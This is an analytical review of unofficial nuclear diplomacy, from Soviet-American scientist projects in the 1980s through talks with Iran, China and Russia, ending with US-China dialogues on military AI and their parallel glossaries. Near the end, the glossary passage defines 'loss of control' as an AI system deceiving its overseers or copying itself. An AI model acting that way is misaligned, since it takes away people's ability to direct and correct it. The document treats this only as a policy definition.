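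The project also bore on the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviets had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set on underground tests. Seismic waves lose less strength beneath the Kazakh site than beneath Nevada, so a Soviet test looks bigger from a distance than an American test of the same size. If the Soviet signal were twice as strong and strength rose in proportion to yield, an analyst who assumed Nevada's geology would mistake a legal 100-kiloton Soviet test for an illegal 200-kiloton one. The true relationship is more complicated, but the error is in the same direction. Cochran said the preliminary data were consistent with Soviet compliance, though other seismologists had already been revising the American estimates.

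### Reactions in Washington and Moscow

The US government was divided over the project. Before the May workshop, DeWind and Cochran briefed John Whitehead, the deputy secretary of state, who neither endorsed the project nor told them not to go. Officials approved the export of the equipment in little more than a week. But Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised the project publicly, and the administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the Pentagon's preferred method of measuring one. The Soviet side refused, so its visitors had to choose the sites while in California, using slides, maps and rock samples. The Nevada stations did not open until April 1988, after Velikhov appealed to Reagan by letter.

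Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all but the smallest American tests for a year, provided the Soviets did not resume theirs. The NRDC said its project had helped win over moderates, who saw a change in the Soviet attitude to verification. House negotiators dropped the measure in talks with the Senate that autumn, and Congress did not force an end to American testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

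The Soviet moratorium ended on 26 February 1987. From then on, a military official flew to each station before a Soviet test and sealed the instruments. Restarting them took so long that by April the stations had been out of operation for about half the time. However, the Americans got advance notice of Soviet tests, which had previously been secret.

In *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (2018), the geophysicists Amramina and Pilipenko say they believe the project broke the deadlock in the test-ban negotiations. Both have worked at the Moscow institute that ran the Soviet side, and their claim seems too strong because a complete ban took another decade. The more limited claim that private scientists got the Soviet Union to accept foreign monitors in 1986 is well supported. Documents from the time confirm the agreement and the dates, and the Reagan administration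 would not have sent anyone to verify a moratorium it opposed. But Gorbachev had already announced that verification would not be an obstacle to a test ban. The scientists gave him a way to demonstrate this, but their success did not keep the moratorium going.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

Velikhov and Cochran planned their next experiment on a flight home from Nevada in 1988. The Soviets wanted a treaty limiting nuclear cruise missiles on ships, but the Americans objected that inspectors could not tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without examining it too closely.

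On 5 July 1989 the Soviet navy let American scientists put a gamma-ray detector about 70 centimetres from a nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*, anchored off Yalta. Cochran (2011) writes in *The Black Sea Experiment* that a KGB officer stood over them to enforce a ten-minute limit. They collected data for about 24 minutes by calling some of their measurements "calibration". The detector identified uranium and plutonium, and a Soviet helicopter detected neutrons from the plutonium at about 70 metres. Two of the day's seven experiments missed the warhead, and shielding could have hidden the warhead from the other five.

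Cochran told Hughes that he "knew you couldn't verify" the removal of warheads from ships, and he thought the experiment was valuable mainly for the attention it attracted. It also showed how much Gorbachev would allow. Yuli Khariton, who ran a Soviet weapons laboratory, later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had ordered the warhead's release over his objections. This account is second-hand, but Khariton had no obvious reason to invent a story in which he was overruled.

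Little evidence suggests that the experiment changed either side's weapons policy. Cochran proposed to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that both navies store their short-range nuclear weapons ashore. Powell rejected this in December 1989, partly because no effective means of verification existed. In September 1991, after a coup had nearly overthrown Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush ordered nearly the same step. Gorbachev followed about a week later, and neither leader required verification. As with the black boxes of 1962, the scientists had worked on a technical obstacle that the governments eventually bypassed.

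In 1987 Velikhov arranged another demonstration, taking American congressmen to a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk whose inland position violated the ABM Treaty. They concluded that it could give early warning of an attack but could not guide interceptors. Velikhov hoped his government would use this finding to defend the radar, but the visit had the opposite result, and two years later the government admitted the violation and began to demolish the building.

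### Separating missile cuts from SDI

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Gorbachev would accept the cuts only as part of a package that also restricted SDI. Reagan refused, and complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the package was aimed at killing the programme. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe. His offer led in December to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles.

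*An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), a tribute to Velikhov by four of his collaborators, gives part of the credit to Andrei Sakharov. The Politburo had let Sakharov return from internal exile in time for an international forum that Velikhov organised in Moscow that February. Sakharov argued there that the Soviet Union could safely ignore space weapons, which he called a "Maginot Line in space", while it negotiated cuts. The collaborators say that nobody rebutted him effectively and that this helped persuade the Politburo.

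A KGB document supports part of this account. On 11 February, three days before the speech, von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the director of the FAS, discussed the speech with Sakharov in his apartment. The KGB had bugged the apartment, and its chief sent Gorbachev a transcript, so the argument for ignoring SDI reached Gorbachev's office in writing before his announcement. But the underlined passages, which von Hippel presumes Gorbachev marked, are mostly facts about the balance of forces. The transcript also shows that Sakharov had already decided to argue for separating the issues when Stone urged him to do so.

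Soviet leaders heard similar advice from people with no connection to Velikhov. According to the National Security Archive (2019), American visitors, including Henry Kissinger, told Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, that the package approach could not work. In an earlier summary of the Soviet documents, reprinted by History News Network, the Archive presents the change as a concession Gorbachev made to American demands because Reagan would not give way.

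Velikhov claimed less influence than his friends credit him with. He told Spencer that Gorbachev had at first been inclined to keep the issues separate, but that the foreign and defence ministries believed the Americans were so far ahead that they would certainly build the system. "I was not strong enough to counteract it," he said. When Spencer asked whether he had urged Gorbachev simply to ignore SDI, he said no, although the tribute lists him among those who had privately argued Sakharov's case.

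The February decision also did only part of what Sakharov wanted. He was talking about long-range weapons, and the Soviets kept seeking limits on SDI. Their proposals in September 1987 included a cap on the brightness of any lasers the Americans tested. The FAS pointed out that one of its own analysts had championed this approach. The resemblance suggests that the idea may have spread through the scientists' contacts, but the INF Treaty did not depend on the United States accepting it.

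Velikhov probably had more influence on the Soviet decision not to build an equivalent of SDI. In late 1983 the defence minister asked him to lead a study of the American plan. Velikhov and his colleagues argued that the Soviet Union could defeat such a system with much cheaper countermeasures, and Gorbachev later adopted that policy. American physicists had reached similar conclusions, but Velikhov would very likely have given the same advice without them. He had his own experience with lasers and had helped to reject a Soviet plan for orbiting interceptors several years earlier.

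### A letter about tanks

Gorbachev's clearest written response to foreign scientists concerned conventional weapons. At a Pugwash meeting in Austria in September 1987, von Hippel and three West European specialists drafted a letter to him. They proposed that both alliances cut their tanks, strike aircraft and other offensive weapons to equal levels, well below what the weaker side then had. This would have required much larger cuts from the Soviet bloc. Gorbachev replied in November that the proposal was "very close to our understanding of the problem".

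In December 1988 Gorbachev announced the withdrawal of 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, and von Hippel says the 1990 treaty on conventional forces followed the letter's approach almost exactly. But Soviet analysts were already promoting the same ideas. One of them, Andrei Kokoshin, had helped von Hippel write a few sentences on the subject for a speech to Gorbachev that February, and von Hippel suspects Kokoshin "may have planted the seed" of the letter. If so, the idea started in Moscow, and a Soviet reformer was using foreign scientists to strengthen his side of a domestic argument. Their support could still have affected policy.

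### Other reasons for Gorbachev's choices

Gorbachev had strong reasons to want arms cuts whatever the scientists told him. Military spending was a heavy burden on a weak economy. Velikhov dismissed the popular claim that SDI ruined the Soviet Union as "complete nonsense", because Moscow spent so little on matching it, but the rest of the arms race was still expensive.

Gorbachev's convictions also predated most of these contacts. Anatoli Cherniaev, his foreign policy aide, recounts in *Gorbachev's Foreign Policy* that in December 1984 Gorbachev told Margaret Thatcher the nuclear age demanded "new political thinking". Von Hippel believes the phrase refers to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, from which Pugwash grew. He may be right, but a shared phrase is weak evidence of influence.

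Reagan mattered too, for more than his refusal to give up SDI. Many American officials treated Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 as propaganda. Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). Eliminating medium-range missiles was originally an American proposal.

Von Hippel gives considerable weight to mass protest. About a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and he thinks such crowds persuaded Gorbachev that the arms industry did not fully control American policy. This is a guess about Gorbachev's thinking, though a scientist has little reason to exaggerate what protesters achieved. Von Hippel also told the Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that scientists are more likely to get a hearing when the public is engaged.

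Together these explanations account for the INF Treaty fairly well, and Gorbachev would probably have signed it without any advice from American scientists. But they don't explain why American seismologists were in Kazakhstan in July 1986. Velikhov's contacts and the foundations' money seem to have been essential to getting them there.

### Gorbachev's remark to Rotblat

Supporters of Pugwash often mention that Gorbachev told Joseph Rotblat that the conferences had influenced his thinking. The source for this private remark is Rotblat, who had devoted much of his life to Pugwash. His memory was not perfect; in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, he dates Millionshchikov's death to 1982, nine years too late. Gorbachev may also have said it out of politeness to an elderly campaigner. Even if Rotblat reported him accurately, the remark is too general to show that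 Pugwash changed any particular decision.

The Soviets used foreign scientists' visits for propaganda to some extent, but they also allowed real scrutiny, as when they let foreigners measure one of their warheads. The Reagan administration official who called Pugwash's leaders tools of the Kremlin was mistaken. Von Hippel did worry on his first trip to Moscow that the Soviets would use the visitors for propaganda. For the February 1987 forum, Aeroflot sent a plane to collect the American guests, who included Gregory Peck and Yoko Ono.

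## What have unofficial nuclear talks with Iran, China and Russia achieved since the Cold War?

Since the Cold War, private Americans have held nuclear talks with Iranians, Chinese and Russians, with very different results. The United States and Iran changed their policies when they reached a nuclear agreement in 2015, but official negotiators were mostly responsible for it, and it has since collapsed. In fifteen years of meetings with the Chinese, the Americans learned a good deal but did not get the official nuclear talks they wanted. A few contacts with Russians have survived the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but there is no sign that they have affected either government's nuclear policy.

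### Fourteen meetings between Americans and Iranians

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a New York foundation, began planning a dialogue with Iran in the autumn of 2001. Its partner was the United Nations Association of the USA, a private group that supports the UN. The United States and Iran had had no diplomatic relations since 1980, so the dialogue had no official talks to assist. President Bush's speech of January 2002, which placed Iran in an "axis of evil", helped delay the first meeting until that December. Slim (2010), in *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, counts fourteen meetings, most of them in Stockholm, where a Swedish peace research institute was the neutral host. Slim wrote the review as an adviser to the fund, so it is not an independent assessment.

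Each side chose its own team, though the Iranians asked the Americans to leave out Iranian-Americans. The American team was made up mainly of senior former diplomats. Stephen Heintz, the fund's president, also took part, which is unusual for a funder. The Iranians were mostly academics well connected to the reformist government of President Mohammad Khatami. Between meetings, the Americans briefed the White House, the State Department and Congress. They also regularly met Iran's ambassador to the UN, who for most of this period was Mohammad Javad Zarif. The Iranian participants told Slim that their reports went to senior officials in Tehran, including the office of the Supreme Leader.

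At first the Iranians were very reluctant to write anything down, but in January 2004 one of them suggested a joint paper for both governments, which the group finished in August 2005. The group proposed a framework modelled on the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China had set out their disagreements and agreed to improve relations anyway. The American participants discussed the paper with senior State Department officials on 1 September.

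By then its Iranian authors were losing their audience. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, had just become president, and the conservatives the Iranian participants tried to recruit seemed unwilling to take the political risk. In September 2007 Iran's foreign minister told the organisers that his government was suspending all such talks while it reviewed its approach to the United States. Two small, informal meetings followed.

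One American participant said the group had convinced important officials in Washington that the Iranian government was strong and would last, while the Bush administration thought it was about to collapse. This would have been a useful correction, but Slim does not connect it to any decision and acknowledges how hard it is to trace a policy back to a conversation.

### Did the private talks lead to the 2015 agreement?

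The fund kept spending money on Iran after the meetings stopped. In 2009 the dialogue grew into a new organisation that, according to the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Iran Project*, supported official negotiations between the two countries. William Luers, a retired ambassador who had led the American side of the dialogue, ran the organisation with Heintz, the former ambassadors Thomas Pickering and Frank Wisner, and Jim Walsh, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

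Philanthropy Roundtable's *Gestating an Iran Deal* puts the fund's support for this project at $4.3 million and says the fund also paid for most of a $4 million campaign. *Philanthropy and the Iran Nukes Deal* reports more than $2 million for work on Iran by the Ploughshares Fund, which specialises in nuclear issues. These figures may overlap. They also include efforts to persuade American officials and members of Congress, so the cost of the meetings with Iranians can't be read from them.

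The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, writes that the 2015 agreement "grew directly out of" the fund's work. Founders Pledge also lists the agreement among the results of Track II dialogues, though it warns that self-promotion makes such claims hard to evaluate. Supporters who want credit for the agreement and opponents who want someone to blame for it both have reason to exaggerate the fund's role.

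Zarif's career is the best evidence that unofficial talks with Iran helped the later official negotiations. When he became foreign minister in August 2013, several private Americans had known him for about a decade, and he went on to negotiate the nuclear agreement. One of those Americans was Suzanne DiMaggio, who organised informal contacts between the two countries. Asia Society's *Meet the Behind-the-Scenes Players in Current US-Iranian Nuclear Negotiations* lists her among those who contacted Zarif soon after his appointment. USIP notes that several participants in earlier unofficial talks had taken key positions in the Obama administration. These people probably understood the other side better than most new negotiators would have.

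But the breakthrough came in secret official talks. American officials met Iranian officials in Oman in July 2012, with the Omani government as go-between. William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, led a delegation there in March 2013 and indicated that the United States might accept strictly limited uranium enrichment in Iran. Hassan Rouhani, the president who appointed Zarif, did not win election until that June. Negotiators worked out much of the November 2013 interim agreement in further secret meetings. The private contacts with Zarif may have helped once he was in office, but the two governments had begun talking without him.

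The 2015 agreement also only partly matches the ideas discussed in the dialogue. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most power reactors or about 90% for weapons. For years the United States had insisted that Iran stop enriching. In March 2008 Luers, Pickering and Walsh drew on the group's discussions in Stockholm to propose, in the *New York Review of Books*, that an international consortium run the enrichment plants on Iranian soil. The agreement did allow enrichment in Iran, but in Iran's own plants and to no more than 3.67%.

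Both plans accepted enrichment in Iran, which was the main American concession. But Iran had been demanding this all along, and Ahmadinejad had publicly offered foreigners a share in the plants in 2005. The negotiators did not adopt the consortium, which was the more distinctive part of the 2008 proposal. They also did not adopt the joint paper's plan for a broad statement on relations, since the agreement dealt only with the nuclear programme.

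Iran was also under heavy sanctions on its oil and banks, and Rouhani had campaigned on getting them lifted. With a US president also willing to make a deal, the two governments would probably have reached some agreement without the private talks. The foundations may have had more influence in the United States. Opponents in Congress tried to reject the agreement in September 2015, but Senate Democrats blocked the vote. If the foundations' money helped keep those senators' support, it did so through lobbying and public argument, not dialogue with Iranians.

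Tehran also used private contacts. Semafor's *How Iran used its ties to a top global NGO* (2024) reports that in spring 2014 Zarif was preparing a proposal to win acceptance for Iran's nuclear programme and looking for ways around Western governments' scepticism. Even if a private expert passes on an argument because it is a good one, officials who learn that a foreign ministry encouraged it will trust the expert less.

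### What happened to the agreement

President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites while American and Iranian negotiators were still in talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the agreement effectively ended on 28 September, when its European members restored the UN sanctions it had suspended. Iran then moved to suspend a new inspection deal with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

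Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which is technically usable in a bomb, probably survived the bombing, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026 American and Iranian officials met in Geneva, and Iran said they had agreed on "guiding principles" for a deal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Says Deal with IAEA Hinges on Lack of Hostile Action*. By early March the United States and Israel were at war with Iran and had killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

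A memorandum of understanding followed in June, but according to Legis1, a policy website, it leaves open whether inspectors will get back into the bombed sites. Iran still belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the limits in the 2015 agreement no longer bind it. In the talks before the June 2025 strikes, Washington had also gone back to demanding that Iran give up enrichment permanently. It had therefore abandoned the one important idea that the 2015 agreement shared with the private proposals, which was to let Iran keep some enrichment.

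### Why the Pentagon stopped paying for talks with China

The nuclear dialogue with China that began in 2004 had the clearer aim of preparing the way for official talks. Roberts (2020), in *Taking Stock*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on 22 meetings, or roughly $230,000 each. Brad Roberts took part in most of them and worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon under Obama. The Pacific Forum's main partner was the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), which has ties to the Chinese military.

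The United States and China came close to establishing official nuclear talks several times. In 2006, Presidents Bush and Hu agreed to begin them, and the two defence ministries held a seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. The ministries then postponed the next session because of an American arms sale to Taiwan, and it never took place. The Obama administration invited China again. According to Roberts, the Chinese experts seemed unanimous in advising their leaders to accept, but the Party leadership refused.

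This case counts against the argument that outsiders can influence a centralised state through a few well-connected experts. The Chinese participants included generals and ambassadors, and by Roberts's account they gave the advice the Americans hoped for. Unlike Velikhov, however, they were not advising a leader who wanted arms control.

The dialogue may have made official talks less attractive to Beijing. Santoro and Gromoll recall that Chinese participants began to call official talks unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. Washington tried to prevent this by offering a detailed briefing on its 2010 nuclear policy review only through official channels, but the Chinese declined. Later they turned down an official briefing on THAAD, an American missile defence system intended for South Korea, then listened to one at the unofficial dialogue and asked detailed questions.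 Unofficial talks let China learn much of what it wanted without facing official demands to reveal the size of its own forces. But Beijing had other reasons to refuse official talks, especially the weakness of its arsenal, and would probably have stayed away anyway.

By 2019 the Americans had lost patience. The Chinese had not held a Beijing round in 2018, would not commit to one in 2019, and were sending lower-ranking people to Hawaii. American officials also felt they were learning less from each meeting, and for years they had threatened to stop paying if China kept refusing official talks. The funding agency wanted to spend the money on dialogues with allies and partners instead. It gave the Chinese until March 2020 to reschedule, and when they did not, it formally ended the series.

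Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed a chapter to *Taking Stock*, puts more of the blame on Washington. Yao says the Chinese postponed the 2018 round because of new American sanctions on the military's equipment department and its head. Chinese participants also had trouble getting visas, and several were harassed at American airports. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the dialogue failed when relations between the two countries broke down.

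### What the Americans learned from the Chinese

The most valuable information came from arguments among the Chinese participants. In 2008 the Americans learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed whether to keep the policy of no first use, a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese participants said the leaders had kept the policy and had decided to improve China's forces rather than greatly enlarge them, because a large increase would contradict the country's claim to be rising peacefully. Participants later said that China would not seek parity with the United States.

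In 2021 researchers found more than 100 new missile silos in China's western desert. In 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Chinese participants may well have described their leaders' thinking accurately in 2008, but that thinking was a poor guide to what the leaders would do a decade later.

The Chinese participants' warnings were a better guide. They had said repeatedly that American missile defences and precision weapons might force China to build a larger arsenal, and that China, unlike the Soviet Union, could afford one. Americans who took this seriously would have been less surprised by the silos. Washington did not limit its missile defences in response, and American participants explained that it could not. They accepted in private that China could already destroy American cities in retaliation, which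 experts call mutual vulnerability, but said no president could admit this to Congress or to allies such as Japan.

Unofficial US-China work on nuclear terms may have had a modest influence on official diplomacy. In 2008 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese counterpart published a glossary of nuclear terms in both languages. China later led an official project in which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on their own glossary. Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, mentions the two together without claiming that one led to the other. Their resemblance suggests some influence, but agreeing on terms is a much smaller achievement than changing nuclear policy.

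David Santoro, who has organised these talks for years and now runs the Pacific Forum, says in the 2022 review that they helped each side to understand the other but seldom produced proposals for solving problems, because participants spent so long explaining their governments' positions. He calls the question of whether the talks moved the two countries closer to official talks "most certainly unanswerable". There is little evidence that the nuclear dialogue affected any official decision, apart from one anonymous witness's account of the war scare of 2020.

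### Private money and the assurances about Taiwan

Private donors then helped revive the talks. Founders Pledge advised on a $200,000 grant for dialogues between the Pacific Forum and CFISS. The grant was slightly less than the Pentagon had spent on an average round, and the first meeting was much smaller than the old ones in Beijing. About six Americans met a Chinese delegation of scholars, analysts and former military officers at a Shanghai hotel for two days in March 2024. The State Department knew of the meeting but did not take part.

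The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. According to *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a Reuters report published in Dawn, the Chinese delegates said they were "absolutely convinced" that China could win such a war with conventional weapons. They also said that China still had a no-first-use policy and did not want nuclear parity. Santoro gave Reuters this account, and Lyle Morris, another American delegate, confirmed it. The Chinese delegates did not respond to Reuters.

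The delegate's assurance that China expected to win without nuclear weapons does not really explain what China would do if that expectation proved wrong, which was the case that worried the Americans. The Pentagon had said a few months earlier that China would consider using nuclear weapons if defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule.

The delegates may also not have known China's war plans. The State Department pointed out to Reuters that the Chinese government compartmentalizes such matters. A retired officer could sincerely describe the declared policy while knowing nothing about them. Even a delegate who knew the war plans could not prevent a future leader from changing them.

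Almost any Chinese delegate would have given this assurance whatever China's plans were, so it should barely change an American analyst's estimate of the risk. A refusal to give it would have been alarming and far more informative.

Some remarks at the earlier rounds are better evidence because the speakers were departing from their government's line, so they had less reason to make them unless they believed them. Santoro and Gromoll recall Chinese participants asking whether China's no-first-use pledge covered Taiwan, since Beijing regards the island as part of China. Others doubted that the pledge would hold if conventional strikes were destroying China's nuclear forces.

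American officials could still use the Shanghai assurance as a starting point by asking Chinese officials to repeat it. They have had little chance to do so because the two governments held just one round of official arms control talks, in November 2023. China did not respond to the American proposals for reducing nuclear risks, and it suspended the talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

Unofficial contact has continued and grown. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) describes a dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025 whose participants hoped that Trump and Xi would soon discuss nuclear weapons. When the two leaders met that October, they concentrated on economic issues. The China-United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong reports that it supported another nuclear dialogue in December, held by a Beijing institute and a British mediation group (CUSEF,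 2025).

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, runs two more dialogues with China. One is about protecting nuclear materials. In July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations brought experts together outside Beijing, at a centre that the American and Chinese governments had opened jointly ten years earlier (NTI 2026). Official cooperation on the subject has broken down since the centre opened. The other dialogue is about "fail-safe" measures, which protect against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. After its second meeting, NTI (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to draw up a detailed work plan and that the Chinese had invited the Americans to an arms control forum in Changsha. These are signs of a healthy dialogue, but neither changes how either country handles its weapons.

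The American and Chinese sides seem as far apart on arms control as they were twenty years ago. In January 2026 Santoro discussed the Pacific Forum talks at JIIA, a Japanese research institute. According to JIIA's *CDAST Roundtable on U.S.-China Nuclear and Strategic Issues* (2026), the Chinese still insisted that the two countries deal with the basic problems in their relationship before discussing arms control.

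### Russia since the invasion of Ukraine

Americans and Russians have the longest history of unofficial nuclear talks, but the talks did little to protect the relationship between their countries. Santoro wrote at the end of 2022 that the two countries' expert communities had "neither prevented nor limited" its collapse. Scientists could not reasonably have been expected to stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but there is also no evidence that their contacts helped to preserve nuclear arms control afterwards. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and its text allowed no further extension.

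Some contact has survived among doctors. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, has held informal monthly video calls between Russian and American medical students and young doctors since the summer of 2021. Christ (2026), in *Bridging Geopolitical Divides*, calls IPPNW one of very few professional associations still in dialogue with Russian colleagues. Michael Christ is IPPNW's executive director, so he has reason to stress how unusual it is, but if he is right, most contact of this kind has ended.

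Christ reports modest results. Participants have published articles in medical journals, attended UN disarmament meetings and joined campaigns against nuclear war. He does not say that any Russian official has heard their views. The organisation had much better access in the 1980s, when its Soviet co-founder, Yevgeny Chazov, was a doctor to the Soviet leadership. Chazov's granddaughter, the cardiologist Olga Trushina, helped to start the calls with Joe Hodgkin, a hospital doctor in Boston. They have kept the contact going but have no comparable way to reach the Kremlin.

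Foreign experts can still meet Russian officials in Moscow. In March 2026 a Russian research institute held a conference there on nuclear proliferation. About half of the 289 participants were Russian, and 49 countries were represented. Deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov and the head of the IAEA attended. IPPNW was invited for the first time, and its policy director met privately with Russian and international officials and experts. Christ does not report any results from these meetings. A large conference gives Russian officials an audience for their views and offers less chance of frank discussion than a small group that meets regularly.

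The physicians have also been rebuilding their links with China. In July 2026 three of them spoke at a Chinese Medical Association conference in Hefei, then met senior academics and health officials there and in Beijing. Christ calls this their most significant contact with China since 2004. The two sides discussed writing joint articles on preventing nuclear war. These might reach Chinese doctors but would not deal with the military questions that CFISS and the Pacific Forum discuss.

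Pugwash remains active, but its latest work is closer to public science than to mediation between rivals. In June 2026 it held a one-day workshop in Stockholm on the effects of nuclear war, particularly on the Nordic countries. Pugwash's collection of the resulting papers, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), appeared in November. Governments may find the collection useful, but it does not give them a way to negotiate with Moscow.

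Some American money is still available for talks that include Russians. Founders Pledge has supported two sets of dialogues among Americans, Chinese and Russians, one through the Carnegie Endowment and one through the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The RAND talks concern space technology with civilian and military uses. The dialogues are small parts of grants worth $2.4 million and $3 million, and it is not publicly known whether they have influenced anyone in government. NTI has been considering a fail-safe workshop for experts from the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, possibly in 2027.

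## Which unofficial US–China dialogues deal with AI, and what do they produce?

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. Some of the twelve may not include Americans. The best documented is between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Experts from the two institutions started with military AI and talk mostly in private. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists, who publish joint statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Smaller series deal with weapons testing, biological risks and trade. So far the dialogues have produced definitions, principles and recommendations, none of which binds a government or a company.

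### Brookings and Tsinghua on military AI

Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) held fourteen rounds of their AI dialogue between October 2019 and February 2026. The Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, paid for the dialogue, and the two teams met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Xu (2025) reported in China Daily that Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, leads the American delegation. More than forty people attended the fourteenth round in Munich, according to CISS (2026).

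Some of the Chinese experts have ties to the military. Of the fourteen people who worked on the Chinese glossary of AI terms, two are professors at the National University of Defense Technology and two are retired senior colonels. None of the fourteen lists a job at an AI company.

By April 2024 the two teams had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. They had also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi endorsed that November. These principles are so broad that either military could accept them without changing any of its weapons.

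Ryan Hass, who has taken part for seven years, says in the Brookings podcast that progress has been "very jagged". Some meetings seem to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue suddenly becomes more productive. If he is right, a funder could easily misjudge the dialogue after one or two rounds.

The agenda has also widened to include dangers from frontier AI in general, whether or not an army is using it. Participants in the thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, worked through hypothetical cases of non-state groups threatening national security and of AI systems behaving inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). In Munich three months later, they discussed biological security and how to stop people losing control of AI systems.

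### Why there are two glossaries

The two teams found early on that each needed to know what the other meant by its terms. Each side wrote its own definitions, and they published them in parallel rather than negotiate shared ones, which might have been too vague to help anyone. They discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, and the American glossary came out that August. In February 2025 they proposed twenty more terms, all related to AI risk, and each side later defined nine of them, as CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records. The American team has since added one term, "loss of control" (January 2026).

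The two entries on autonomous weapons show how much a definition can matter. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition, which is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Under this definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop it.

CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) follows a 2022 Chinese government paper, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones that states should ban and "acceptable" ones that they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

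- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops in ways that people can't predict.

Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield, picks out enemy radar vehicles and destroys them without human approval, but an operator can recall it at any time. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition, because an operator can stop it and it attacks only certain targets. If the two governments agreed to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons, Americans might assume that the ban applied to this drone, while China could go on building it without violating the agreement. A ban on the Chinese terms would prohibit very little, because few generals would want a weapon that nobody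 can stop and that kills indiscriminately.

The Chinese definition is sometimes stricter than the American one. The Chinese entry for "meaningful human control" calls for a person to confirm the weapon's choices at critical points, including just before a strike. The American entry calls for a properly tested weapon and for operators who make informed decisions and have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. A properly tested drone launched by a well-informed officer might meet the American definition but not the Chinese one if nobody approves each strike. The Chinese entry also says that the phrase is not an official military term, so its stricter reading doesn't commit the Chinese military to anything.

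The definitions of "loss of control" differ too. The American entry defines it as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because the system deceives them or copies itself. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also includes any system that fails to work towards the goals people intended, even if they could switch it off. It also lists terrorists learning from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons under this heading, which Americans would normally call misuse. Two delegations could therefore agree to discuss loss of control but arrive with different subjects in mind, much as the two governments did at their official meeting on AI in 2024.

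The glossary is useful because it lets negotiators compare the two sides' definitions, though they would still have to settle the differences. Many of the American definitions are quoted from Pentagon documents. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest, calls the glossary more technically precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms, but because of those quotations, that can't be true of much of it.

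### What the scientists' statements say

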